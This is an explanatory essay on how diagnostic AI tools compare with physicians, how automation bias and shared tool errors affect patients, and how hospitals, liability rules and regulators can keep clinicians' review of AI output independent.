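The comparison has since moved further in AI's favour. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard-led study, tested OpenAI's o1-preview on published and written cases, and the later o1 on 76 real patients from a Boston emergency department. Two other physicians scored the diagnoses without knowing whether they came from a person or a model. The table shows how often each person or model gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one.

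| Stage | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to hospital | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead was largest at triage, when the least information was available. The model and the physicians worked only from text, so the physicians could not use what they would have noticed at the bedside. On another set of cases, o1-preview was not significantly better than physicians at listing the diagnoses most dangerous to miss.

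These figures compare a model with a doctor, but they do not show what the doctor could add to the model. At triage, o1 was wrong about 25 patients and the first physician was right about 42. Based on the published totals, that physician could have been right about all 25 of the patients o1 got wrong or about none of them.

Current models are much stronger than the ones in these trials. o1-preview gave the exact or a very close diagnosis in 88.6% of 70 published cases, compared with 72.9% for GPT-4. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and the leading models of late 2026 are several generations newer. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, compared eight sets of model-written second opinions on difficult cases, and GPT-5.6-Sol scored highest on every component. As models improve, a doctor who overrules one is more likely to be wrong, unless the doctor knows something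 the model doesn't.

Doctors often know something useful, but the usual way of combining their judgment with an AI's may waste it. In a 2025 study by Lam and colleagues, *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions*, the combined suggestions of several clinicians improved AI models' diagnoses of complex cases. The study of physicians and LLMs by Zöller and colleagues also found that adding one physician's list improved every model's results. In both studies, a model or a fixed rule combined the opinions. Usually, a single doctor sees the AI's answer and then decides, and many of the earlier experiments showed that a doctor in this position may reject good advice and accept bad advice.

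PRAIM provides rare data on human review in routine practice. Radiologists in the AI group still read the 154,891 examinations that the tool had tagged as normal. They recalled 1,905 of the women examined and found 20 cancers. Eisemann and colleagues estimated that if nobody had read these images, the gain in detection would have fallen only from 17.6% to 16.7%, and recalls would have been 15% lower than in the comparison group.

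Human review did add little on those examinations. But the tool had missed the 20 cancers, so their number also measures how well the tool is working. If a faulty update had made the tool tag 200 cancers as normal, radiologists reading the images could have noticed within weeks. Without that review, doctors would have found the cancers over months or years, as the women developed symptoms or returned for screening.

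The tag may already have weakened this check. In the comparison group, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the tool would have tagged as normal. At the same rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found 36 cancers among the examinations tagged as normal, but they found 20. This could be a sign of overreliance, but the numbers are small and the radiologists chose which images to read with the tool. They also recalled a slightly larger share of the tagged women than the comparison group did, which does not suggest that they had stopped checking those images.

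Some clinicians think that the loss of human skill will matter less as technology improves. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at MetroHealth, who once worried that younger doctors trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, surgeons could handle many of the complications without open surgery. The comparison is encouraging, but a doctor who accepts a wrong all-clear may not notice the error as readily as a surgeon usually notices a complication.

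### How scattered human errors are

Clinicians' errors vary less from hospital to hospital than the third premise implies. Doctors at different hospitals learn from similar textbooks and follow the same national guidelines. If those guidelines describe a disease mainly as it appears in men, for example, doctors everywhere may miss it in women. They also order the same kinds of scan, so they all miss a tumour that does not show up on a mammogram.

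In the skin lesion data that Toups and colleagues reanalysed, the two dermatologists' errors had a correlation of roughly 0.5, assuming the two were about equally accurate.

Breast screening shows the same pattern. Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading*, added a tool after two radiologists had read each mammogram and found cancers that both had missed, at a rate of 0.7 to 1.6 per 1,000 women. For comparison, the programme in PRAIM found about six cancers per 1,000 women in total.

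Many other cancers are invisible on screening images, and most of these would be missed no matter who or what read the images. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) reviewed the screening images of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. Radiologists could see no sign of cancer in 69% of them, even in retrospect. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, a similar review of 46 cancers, the figure was 41%.

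AI tools find some, but not most, of the cancers that radiologists miss. The tool in the review of 46 cancers marked the right place in 35% and the wrong place in 24%. In *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, the tool located only 3 of 18 cancers that radiologists had missed. These studies included only cancers that the original readers had missed, so they cannot show how many another radiologist would have caught.

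Human judgement still varies more than a model's. Brodeur and colleagues compared the models' estimates of disease probability on five primary care cases with those of 553 practitioners, and the practitioners' estimates varied much more. The practitioners could still share a bias, since widely spread estimates can mostly be too high. But in Zöller and colleagues' study, five physicians together did far better than one, which could not happen if they all failed on the same patients.

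Human errors are therefore partly shared, so replacing them with a tool's errors adds less correlation than the third premise implies. But a tool's shared errors can change faster. A new guideline is public, and doctors debate it and adopt it at different speeds, whereas a software update can change the output at every hospital overnight, and the doctors may not know.

### When shared errors matter despite a lower average

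A shared tool can make second opinions less useful. Suppose doctors without a tool each miss 20% of cases, and their misses are independent. Two hospitals would then both miss 4% of cases. Now suppose a shared tool cuts each doctor's miss rate to 10%, but doctors always defer to it. A second hospital would repeat every miss, so both would miss 10% of cases.

| | Missed by one hospital | Missed by both |
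|---|---|---|
| Shared tool | 10% | 10% |
| No tool, independent errors | 20% | 4% |
| No tool, correlation of 0.25 | 20% | 8% |
| No tool, correlation of 0.5 | 20% | 12% |

For patients who visit two hospitals, the shared tool and the doctors do equally well when the correlation between doctors' errors is 0.375. If doctors' errors overlap as much as the two dermatologists' did, the tool is better even for these patients. If the correlation is below 0.375, the tool is worse for them but still better for the many patients who visit only one hospital.

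An LLM's advice can also be less independent if the model is given the doctor's opinion first. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI recommended all the same next steps as the clinician in 52% of cases when it answered second and 24% when it answered first.

A lower average miss rate can also hide a group of patients whom the tool fails everywhere. Suppose doctors miss 20% of patients with a disease, whichever form they have. A tool reduces this to 10% for most patients but raises it to 90% for the 2% with an unusual form. The overall miss rate falls to 11.6% at every hospital, but patients with the unusual form are missed 4.5 times as often as before, whichever hospital they go to.

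The large studies are reassuring about groups that researchers can name in advance. The gain in MASAI was consistent across ages and levels of breast density, and the gain among US veterans did not vary by sex, race or ethnicity. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography tool on 115,973 NHS mammograms and found no systematic differences between demographic groups. These results don't rule out a failure on a rare type of tumour, because such a failure might account for only a few of MASAI's 82 interval cancers.

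Finally, many missed diagnoses at once can do more harm than the sum of their individual harms. For most diseases, a missed diagnosis harms the patient equally whether or not other patients are also missed. But if hospitals discover that a tool has missed thousands of patients, they must trace and re-examine them all, and other patients wait longer. With an infectious disease, missed patients also infect others, and an outbreak may grow too large to contain.

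A good trial result already includes any blind spots the tool had at the time, since the patients it missed count against it. The result is much weaker evidence of how the tool will perform after the tool, the scanners or the patients change. Vara's software had ten updates during PRAIM, three of which changed the AI models. Researchers running Google's tool at 12 NHS sites had to reset its threshold because the images differed from the earlier ones.

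Good results also lead more hospitals to adopt a tool, so a later fault does more harm. Vara's *PRAIM* reports that the company's tool is in 40% of Germany's national screening centres. The Veterans Health Administration used its own study to justify buying CAD for all of its roughly 155 endoscopy units, which perform about 240,000 colonoscopies a year.

### A break-even example

Suppose 10,000 patients a year in one country have a certain disease, and doctors without a tool miss 1,000 of them. A tool shared by every hospital reduces this to 500. But occasionally an update makes the tool miss every case of one form of the disease, which 2,000 of the patients have. If doctors always defer to the tool, they miss all 2,000. They would have missed 100 of these even if the tool were working, so the fault adds 1,900 misses a year.

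The tool prevents 500 misses every year and causes 1,900 extra for each year that a fault lasts. It breaks even when

years between faults = (1,900 / 500) × years a fault lasts = 3.8 × years a fault lasts

To allow for harm that grows faster than the number of cases, suppose that every miss above 1,000 in a year counts as three. A year with the fault has 2,400 misses, which count as 1,000 + 3 × 1,400 = 5,200. The 500 misses in a normal year with the tool still count as 500, so the fault now adds 4,700, and the multiplier rises from 3.8 to 9.4.

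| How long each fault lasts | Break-even gap between faults, every miss equal | Break-even gap, misses above 1,000 count triple |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | About 1 year | About 1 year |
| 1 year | 3.8 years | 9.4 years |
| 5 years | 19 years | 47 years |

If someone corrects each fault within three months, the tool is worth having even if a new fault appears nearly every year. A year with such a fault has 975 misses, still fewer than the 1,000 without a tool, so the penalty for large numbers never applies. If faults last five years, even one in a working lifetime could cancel the benefit. The errors in QRISK2 lasted about seven years, although they were much smaller for each patient.

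No public data show how often such faults occur, so the example does not establish whether a real tool is above or below the break-even line. The answer also depends heavily on how many patients fall in the blind spot. If only 200 patients a year had the affected form, a fault would add 190 misses a year, and the tool would remain better on average even if nobody corrected the fault. The objection to the tool would then be that it fails patients with that form year after year, rather than that it harms patients overall.

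A fault does less harm if doctors do not always defer to the tool. If they still recognised half of the 2,000 affected patients, the fault would add 900 misses a year instead of 1,900, and the multiplier would fall from 3.8 to 1.8. Such doctors might also overrule the tool more often when it is right, but even if this raised ordinary misses from 500 to 600 a year, the multiplier would be only 2.2.

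## Keeping clinicians' judgement independent

In the break-even example, a faulty update would add 900 missed diagnoses a year instead of 1,900 if doctors still recognised half of the affected patients. Hospitals can protect that ability in several ways, but researchers have tested only some of them. Randomised trials have tested warnings about particular answers and reminders of who is responsible. The case for hiding uncertain output, planting test cases and scheduling work without AI rests mostly on opinion and inference from other experiments.

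### Warnings that draw on other models

The most direct test of a warning is *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026 by the Lahore team that had earlier studied flawed ChatGPT advice. In the study, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six written cases and could open a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the six recommendations.

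According to the trial's registration, the researchers generated every recommendation in advance, so skill at writing prompts could not affect the results. The cases came in random order during a supervised session of about 75 minutes. One group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw two warnings:

- ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, as a reminder that it makes mistakes
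- a rating of the particular recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light

The researchers produced the rating by prompting three LLMs from different families (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) for their confidence in the recommendation and averaging the answers.

| Light | Average confidence of the three models |
|---|---|
| Red | Below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy |
| Orange | Above its benchmark accuracy but below 100% |
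| Green | 100% |

Reviewers graded the reasoning, final diagnosis and proposed next steps without knowing which group each physician was in. The group with warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

If the whole 7.6-point gain came from the three cases with flawed advice, scores on those cases rose by about 15 points. In the team's earlier trial, flawed advice in three of six cases lowered the average score by 14 points, so the warnings may have recovered about half of such a loss. This comparison is rough because the trials used different versions of ChatGPT and the true gain could be much smaller.

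The trial also can't show which of the two warnings helped. Half of the recommendations were wrong, so the benchmark figure almost certainly made ChatGPT look more reliable than it was in that session. The traffic light is therefore more likely to have helped. But any conspicuous warning might have made physicians more careful, and a third group shown randomly coloured lights would have tested that. The overall score doesn't show how often a red light led physicians to reject good advice.

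The rating can flag an error only if at least one of the three models gives the wrong answer low confidence. Suppose ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy is 90%. If two models give a wrong recommendation 95% confidence and the third gives it 50%, the average is 80% and the light is red. If all three give it 95%, the light is orange, as it would be for many correct recommendations.

A larger example shows how much this matters. Take 100 wrong recommendations, and suppose each of the three models accepts 30 of them.

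| How the models' mistakes fall | Accepted by each model | Accepted by all three |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 30 | About 3 |
| 20 of the 100 fool every model, the rest independently | 30 | About 20 |

The models are equally good in both rows, but in the second row the physician gets no useful warning about a fifth of the errors. The light may even do harm in those cases. In the dermatology study of CORA, physicians abandoned correct answers far more often when the wrong advice seemed to have support.

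The trial's design made this problem less likely to appear. GPT-5.1 both gave the advice and helped rate it, but the researchers had planted the errors, so it could flag mistakes it had not made. In practice, GPT-5.1 would be rating its own mistakes and would often accept them. The other two models would make some of the same mistakes, since when two LLMs are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer more often than they would by chance. The warning would probably catch fewer real errors than planted ones. A trial could measure the difference by using mistakes the model had made itself.

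If many hospitals adopted the same three raters, they would also share any errors that all three miss. Each hospital would have to pay for three more assessments of every recommendation, and physicians would have to keep taking the lights seriously after many false alarms.

### Recording one's own reading first

A simpler measure is to hide the tool's output until the clinician has recorded a diagnosis. Clinicians cannot anchor on advice they have not seen, and they have to examine the whole image or case themselves. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports that the researcher Michael Bernstein and his colleagues think reading twice may take longer but should, in theory, reduce anchoring and automation bias.

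So far, experiments give this theory little support. In Pesapane's study, wrong ratings were about equally likely to mislead radiologists whether the radiologists saw them before or after forming a first impression. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the order made no significant difference to clinicians' scores. The physicians using CORA all answered before seeing its advice, and they still abandoned about a third of their right answers when that advice was wrong. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that researchers need to study these workflows further.

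Having clinicians read an image before they see the AI's output may also do little to keep them from becoming too sure. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI tool's output and gave reasons for any change. When they changed a rating, they cited an overlooked finding about as often as greater trust in the AI. Trust in the AI was the main reason for changes in confidence alone, so some residents apparently felt surer without having found anything new in the image.

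The better argument for recording a first reading is the data it gives the hospital. With both the first and the final diagnosis on file, a department can calculate how often its clinicians keep a correct diagnosis when the tool is wrong, check whether unaided readings are getting worse, and count the cases in which the clinician and the tool were both wrong. It can also send cases where they disagree to a second clinician, as double-reading programmes do, so that the person who has just seen the tool's answer doesn't decide alone.

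The data would be misleading if clinicians put less effort into the first reading because they knew the tool's output would follow. Alberdi and colleagues suspected that some CAD users did this with doubtful cases. Doing a first reading without the tool also takes extra time, which reduces the savings that lead many departments to buy one.

### Prompts about responsibility

Clinicians might check AI advice more carefully if reminded that the decision is theirs. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested this with licensed physicians in an online simulation. They randomly assigned 105 physicians and analysed the 96 who passed attention checks. Each physician diagnosed ten cases adapted from the Chinese medical licensing examination, five easy and five difficult, and rated their confidence. GPT-5.2 then gave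 its own diagnosis with reasons. If the two diagnoses differed, the physician could revise theirs.

The groups differed only in what they read about responsibility. The last column gives the average gap between physicians' confidence and their accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better.

| Group | Final accuracy | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.193 |
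| Responsibility shared equally | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Reminder of responsibility on disagreement | 71.7% | 0.040 |

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made no detectable difference to their accuracy. Telling them that responsibility was equal clearly widened the gap between their confidence and their accuracy. It may also have lowered their accuracy, though that could be due to chance. The group that received reminders on disagreement was 12.5 percentage points more accurate than the control group (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7).

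Liu and Wu attribute the gain to prompting physicians at the moment of conflict. But the other two experimental groups also saw a reminder of their group's arrangement before confirming a diagnosis, so the wording may have mattered as much as the timing. Physicians in the best-performing group agreed with the AI and changed their diagnoses more often than the control group. The researchers did not analyse right and wrong advice separately, so the prompt may have worked mainly by getting physicians to accept good advice they would otherwise have ignored, which is useful but doesn't protect anyone from the tool's mistakes.

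The prompt also never appeared when the physician and the AI agreed, because the system moved straight to the next case, so nothing prompted a second look if both had made the same mistake. Software could require physicians to give a reason every time they agree, such as the patient finding that best supports the diagnosis, but Liu and Wu did not test this. The closest evidence comes from CORA, whose users had to mark whether each cited passage supported its answer and were still misled by apparent support. Asking physicians for evidence from the patient's own record or images would probably help more than asking for their opinion of the tool's explanation.

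Any prompt that appears in every case takes time, and clinicians may soon answer it with a stock phrase. Liu and Wu warn that alert fatigue could weaken even their more selective prompt.

### Hiding uncertain output

Many tools calculate a confidence score for each answer, and a hospital could show clinicians only the answers with high scores. In the trial on throat biopsies, this would have withheld the model's wrong predictions on all six cancers it missed. Some of those predictions misled pathologists despite having low confidence scores.

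However, hiding an uncertain answer also withholds it when it is right, often in the difficult cases where a clinician most needs help. The results for CORA allow a rough estimate of this cost. Its users corrected 64% of their own errors when the advice was right and gave up 35% of their right answers when it was wrong. Let e be the share of uncertain outputs that are wrong and a the share of those cases that the clinician gets right alone. If the two kinds of error are independent, showing the output helps on balance when

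(1 − e) × (1 − a) × 0.64 > e × a × 0.35

| Clinician's accuracy alone | Showing the output helps if it is wrong in fewer than |
|---|---|
| 60% | 55% of cases |
| 80% | 31% of cases |
| 90% | 17% of cases |

Seeing output that is wrong in half of cases would thus help a clinician who is right 60% of the time but hurt one who is right 90% of the time. A single cut-off for the whole hospital would therefore suit some staff badly. The calculation also treats every wrong diagnosis as equally harmful, but a hospital might prefer to show uncertain warnings and withhold uncertain all-clears.

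A tool can give a wrong result with high confidence, especially for a form of disease that was missing from its training data. If uncertain results were hidden, clinicians at every hospital using the tool would still see these errors, and they might check the results less because they know that only high-confidence ones are shown. There is a hint of this in the German screening study, where radiologists found fewer cancers than expected among the examinations that the tool had tagged as normal, though the numbers are small.

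A blank screen can also mislead clinicians. The readers in Alberdi's study appear to have taken missing marks as evidence that nothing was wrong, so the software would have to display a notice that it had provided no assessment of the case.

The most thorough version of this measure uses the tool's findings without showing any of them to radiologists. In an editorial on Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment, the radiologist Pascal Baltzer suggested using AI to triage cases, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023). Radiologists would then read every image without the tool's marks or ratings. False marks and ratings could not mislead them, but they would also miss the cancers they would have found only with the tool's marks.

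### Planted test cases

A department can test whether its clinicians still catch the tool's errors by adding a few stored cases, with known diagnoses and wrong output from the tool, to the ordinary worklist and recording how often clinicians overrule it. Baltzer recommends something similar, performance benchmarking with continuous feedback, but bases this on expert judgement rather than a trial.

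The number of planted cases determines what such a test can detect. A clinician who catches 70% of errors could easily score anywhere from 50% to 90% on 20 cases, which is too imprecise to judge one person unless the score is extreme. If ten similar clinicians each read 20 cases, the margin of error for the group shrinks to about six points either way. The department would then have a good chance of noticing a drop like the 32-point one in the Nottingham study.

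Planted errors might also keep clinicians alert, because people are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. But earlier attempts to reduce automation bias by letting people experience failures had little success, so there is a stronger case for using planted errors to measure the bias than to reduce it.

The extra reading takes little time. The larger practical problem is keeping the fictitious results out of patients' records and making sure nobody acts on them. This is easier with a mammogram, which a department can remove from the list after it is read, than with an emergency patient, whom the doctor would expect to examine.

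### Scheduled work without AI

Practising without the tool should help clinicians keep or regain a skill. The chest radiologists who stopped using AI were again reporting more nodules within three months, but this may be partly because they were rereading the same scans.

The Polish endoscopists did nearly half of their colonoscopies in the second period without the AI tool, but their detection rate in those examinations still fell, unlike the rate at the Japanese centre. If lost skill or attention caused the Polish decline, alternating between work with and without AI was not enough to prevent it there. What clinicians do on days without AI may matter more than how many such days they have, and feedback on what they missed could make those days more useful.

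When clinicians work without AI to keep up their skills, they may miss findings in some patients. In the US veterans' study, the tool raised the adenoma detection rate by about five percentage points. If an endoscopist did 100 of 1,000 colonoscopies a year without it, about five fewer patients would have an adenoma found. A hospital might accept this to keep its staff ready for an outage. In radiology and pathology, clinicians can avoid this risk to patients altogether by practising on stored images whose diagnoses are already known.

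Hospitals have begun to act without waiting for trials. Diaz (2026) reports in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*, an October report for Becker's Hospital Review, that they are introducing safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. Banner Health, a US hospital system, scrutinises every AI tool before trainees can use it, according to *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026). This can keep an unsuitable tool away from trainees, but the hospital would still have to test trainees without AI to learn whether a suitable tool was holding them back.

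Others are still deciding which skills to protect. Tanner reports that Eric Poon, the chief health information officer at Duke Health, told a conference that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable" and asked which skills clinicians need to retain. A hospital would need to answer that before scheduling practice without AI, since practising every skill would take far more time than practising the few that staff need in an outage or to catch the tool's worst errors.

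### How liability can reward deference

A clinician who overrules a tool also takes a legal risk. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), an Axios report of November 23, describes experiments by Bernstein and colleagues in which members of the public acted as jurors. In the main study, published in NEJM AI in June 2025, more than 1,300 people read about two fictional lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed something on a scan, and the researchers varied what participants read about AI.

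In one case the radiologist missed bleeding in the brain. The table combines Bettelheim's figures with those in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

| What the mock jurors read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
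| The AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

In the other case, a missed lung cancer, 78.7% of jurors sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer. Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they learned the AI's error rate.

These verdicts give radiologists a legal incentive to defer to the AI. A radiologist who wrongly dismisses a flag is more likely to lose in court than one who had no AI, so ordering another scan is legally safer even when the flag looks false. In the earlier example of 10,000 women, a radiologist who recalled every flagged woman for legal safety would recall hundreds needlessly. Bernstein is concerned about this kind of defensive medicine, and two radiologists in the aneurysm experiment expected to practise it.

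When the tool flags nothing, the legal incentive is reversed. A radiologist who misses a bleed that the AI also missed is no worse off in court than one who worked without AI, and possibly better off. Telling jurors the AI's error rate helps the radiologist further. It is fair for jurors to know that AI makes mistakes, but this gives the radiologist less legal reason to search for the cases the tool misses, where an independent check is most useful.

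The experiment measured the reactions of people who read a short description, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides and deliberate together. Every radiologist in the study had made a mistake, but none had followed a false flag and harmed a patient with unnecessary treatment. The study also didn't measure whether radiologists change their decisions because of how jurors might judge them.

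A physician can reduce this risk by reading the scan before seeing the AI's result. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a follow-up with 282 participants and a similar case. The AI correctly flagged a bleed, but the radiologist dismissed it, and the patient received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered brain damage. When the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result in view, 74.7% of participants sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had read it first without AI and then again with it.

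The patient was harmed in the same way in both versions, so participants were rewarding the radiologist's procedure. They may have seen two readings as a sign of independent judgement and a single reading as careless. Hospitals therefore have better evidence for the legal benefit of recording a first reading than for the medical benefit. Patients could still benefit if the recordings lead to better data on how radiologists perform without AI, but a hurried first reading would also satisfy these jurors.

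The pattern may extend to treatment. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* presented participants, including physicians and members of the public in Germany, with the story of a patient with ovarian cancer who was harmed by a chemotherapy dose. The experiment varied whether the AI had recommended a standard or an unusual dose and whether the physician had accepted the advice. The paper concludes that following AI advice can reduce a physician's perceived liability. The law may move in the same direction. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* reports the argument that if using AI becomes part of the standard of care, courts could hold physicians negligent for ignoring it, which would pressure them to follow the AI against their own judgement.

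Cambridge Judge Business School describes two experiments from 2026 on how the public reacts when a hospital harms a patient. Participants held the hospital more responsible, and were more likely to consider legal action, when AI was involved than when only a human doctor was. They reacted less harshly if the doctor had combined the AI's output with an independent assessment than if the AI had done most of the work.

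The researchers suggest that hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaborative process. This gives hospitals a reason to keep doctors involved, but the public responds to a description of that involvement. A hospital could gain the same protection by having a doctor approve 200 images an hour. The doctor would then take much of the blame for errors they had no time to find. Bettelheim quotes Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently considered physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

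### Who should pay for a shared error

In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Under its policy, hospitals, insurers and vendors that require physicians to use a product would be responsible for its harmful errors, according to Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*. The association also wants developers to carry liability insurance and publish performance data.

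The law's effect on deference to the tool would depend on its wording. If it protected a physician who followed wrong advice but not one who overruled right advice, it would strengthen the incentive to agree with the tool. A law that protected any physician who had made and recorded a reasonable assessment, whether or not it agreed with the tool, would avoid this problem but would be harder to apply, because courts would have to decide what counts as reasonable.

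Moving liability to developers has a clearer advantage when many hospitals share a tool. If the tool misses a diagnosis in one patient at each of 100 hospitals, each physician faces a single lawsuit and has little power to change the software. A developer facing all 100 lawsuits would have a strong reason to find the fault and the means to correct it. But contracts can shield developers from this liability. Bettelheim writes that the developer of a heart screening tool was not held liable in an Alabama wrongful death case because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

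In Liu and Wu's simulation, physicians who bore full responsibility were no more accurate than the control group, which also gives some reason to doubt that concentrating responsibility on physicians makes patients safer. But nobody in the simulation could be sued, and the fear of a real lawsuit might have a larger effect, good or bad.

### What regulators require of human review

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include AI in medical devices that need outside assessment, which covers most diagnostic software. The people who oversee a system must be able to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the article calls automation bias, and to disregard or override that output. Under the original Act, these duties would apply to medical devices from August 2, 2027.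 Amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 put this back to August 2, 2028 at the latest.

Clinicians must be able to override a tool to act as a check on it, but awareness of automation bias seems to protect them little, since even the trained physicians in the first Lahore trial did much worse with flawed advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias. A developer could meet the article's wording with a warning in the manual and a button for rejecting the output, but neither would show that clinicians reject the output when they should.

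US law relies on human review in a different way. It exempts some decision-support software from FDA regulation, but only if the professional can review the basis for a recommendation and does not need to rely primarily on it. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so CAD tools remain medical devices. It matters most for software that works from a patient's record or answers questions in prose.

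The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. Earlier guidance expected exempt software to offer a list of options, but the agency now accepts a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate. A list is not necessarily safer, even though a single recommendation may seem to invite clinicians to defer. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4's wrong answers misled radiologists more often when it listed five diagnoses than when it gave one.

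A more serious weakness is the assumption that a professional who can review the basis for a recommendation will find its errors. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of hospital AI, notes that physicians cannot effectively validate an algorithm's results if its logic is opaque. The study of CORA comes close to testing whether LLM products solve this problem by citing sources. Physicians in the study had to review the passages behind each answer, but they still lost about a third of their right answers when the advice was wrong.

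They also kept the other two-thirds, so their review had some value. The radiologists in the German screening study likewise found some cancers that the tool had tagged as normal. The evidence supports human review as a partial safeguard. Its strength varies with the task, the clinician and how the tool presents its answer, so the evidence doesn't justify exempting software from other checks on the assumption that a professional will catch its mistakes.

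Neither Article 14 nor the US exemption requires anyone to measure how often that happens. Before selling a tool, a developer could give clinicians a set of cases that the tool gets wrong and compare their decisions with and without its output. Hospitals could repeat the test with planted cases after each major update. The FDA is considering whether AI devices need a new regulatory framework, but AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, opposes monitoring that adds burdens regardless of a product's actual risk. A short test on known errors would at least measure that risk when the clinician is the only safeguard left.
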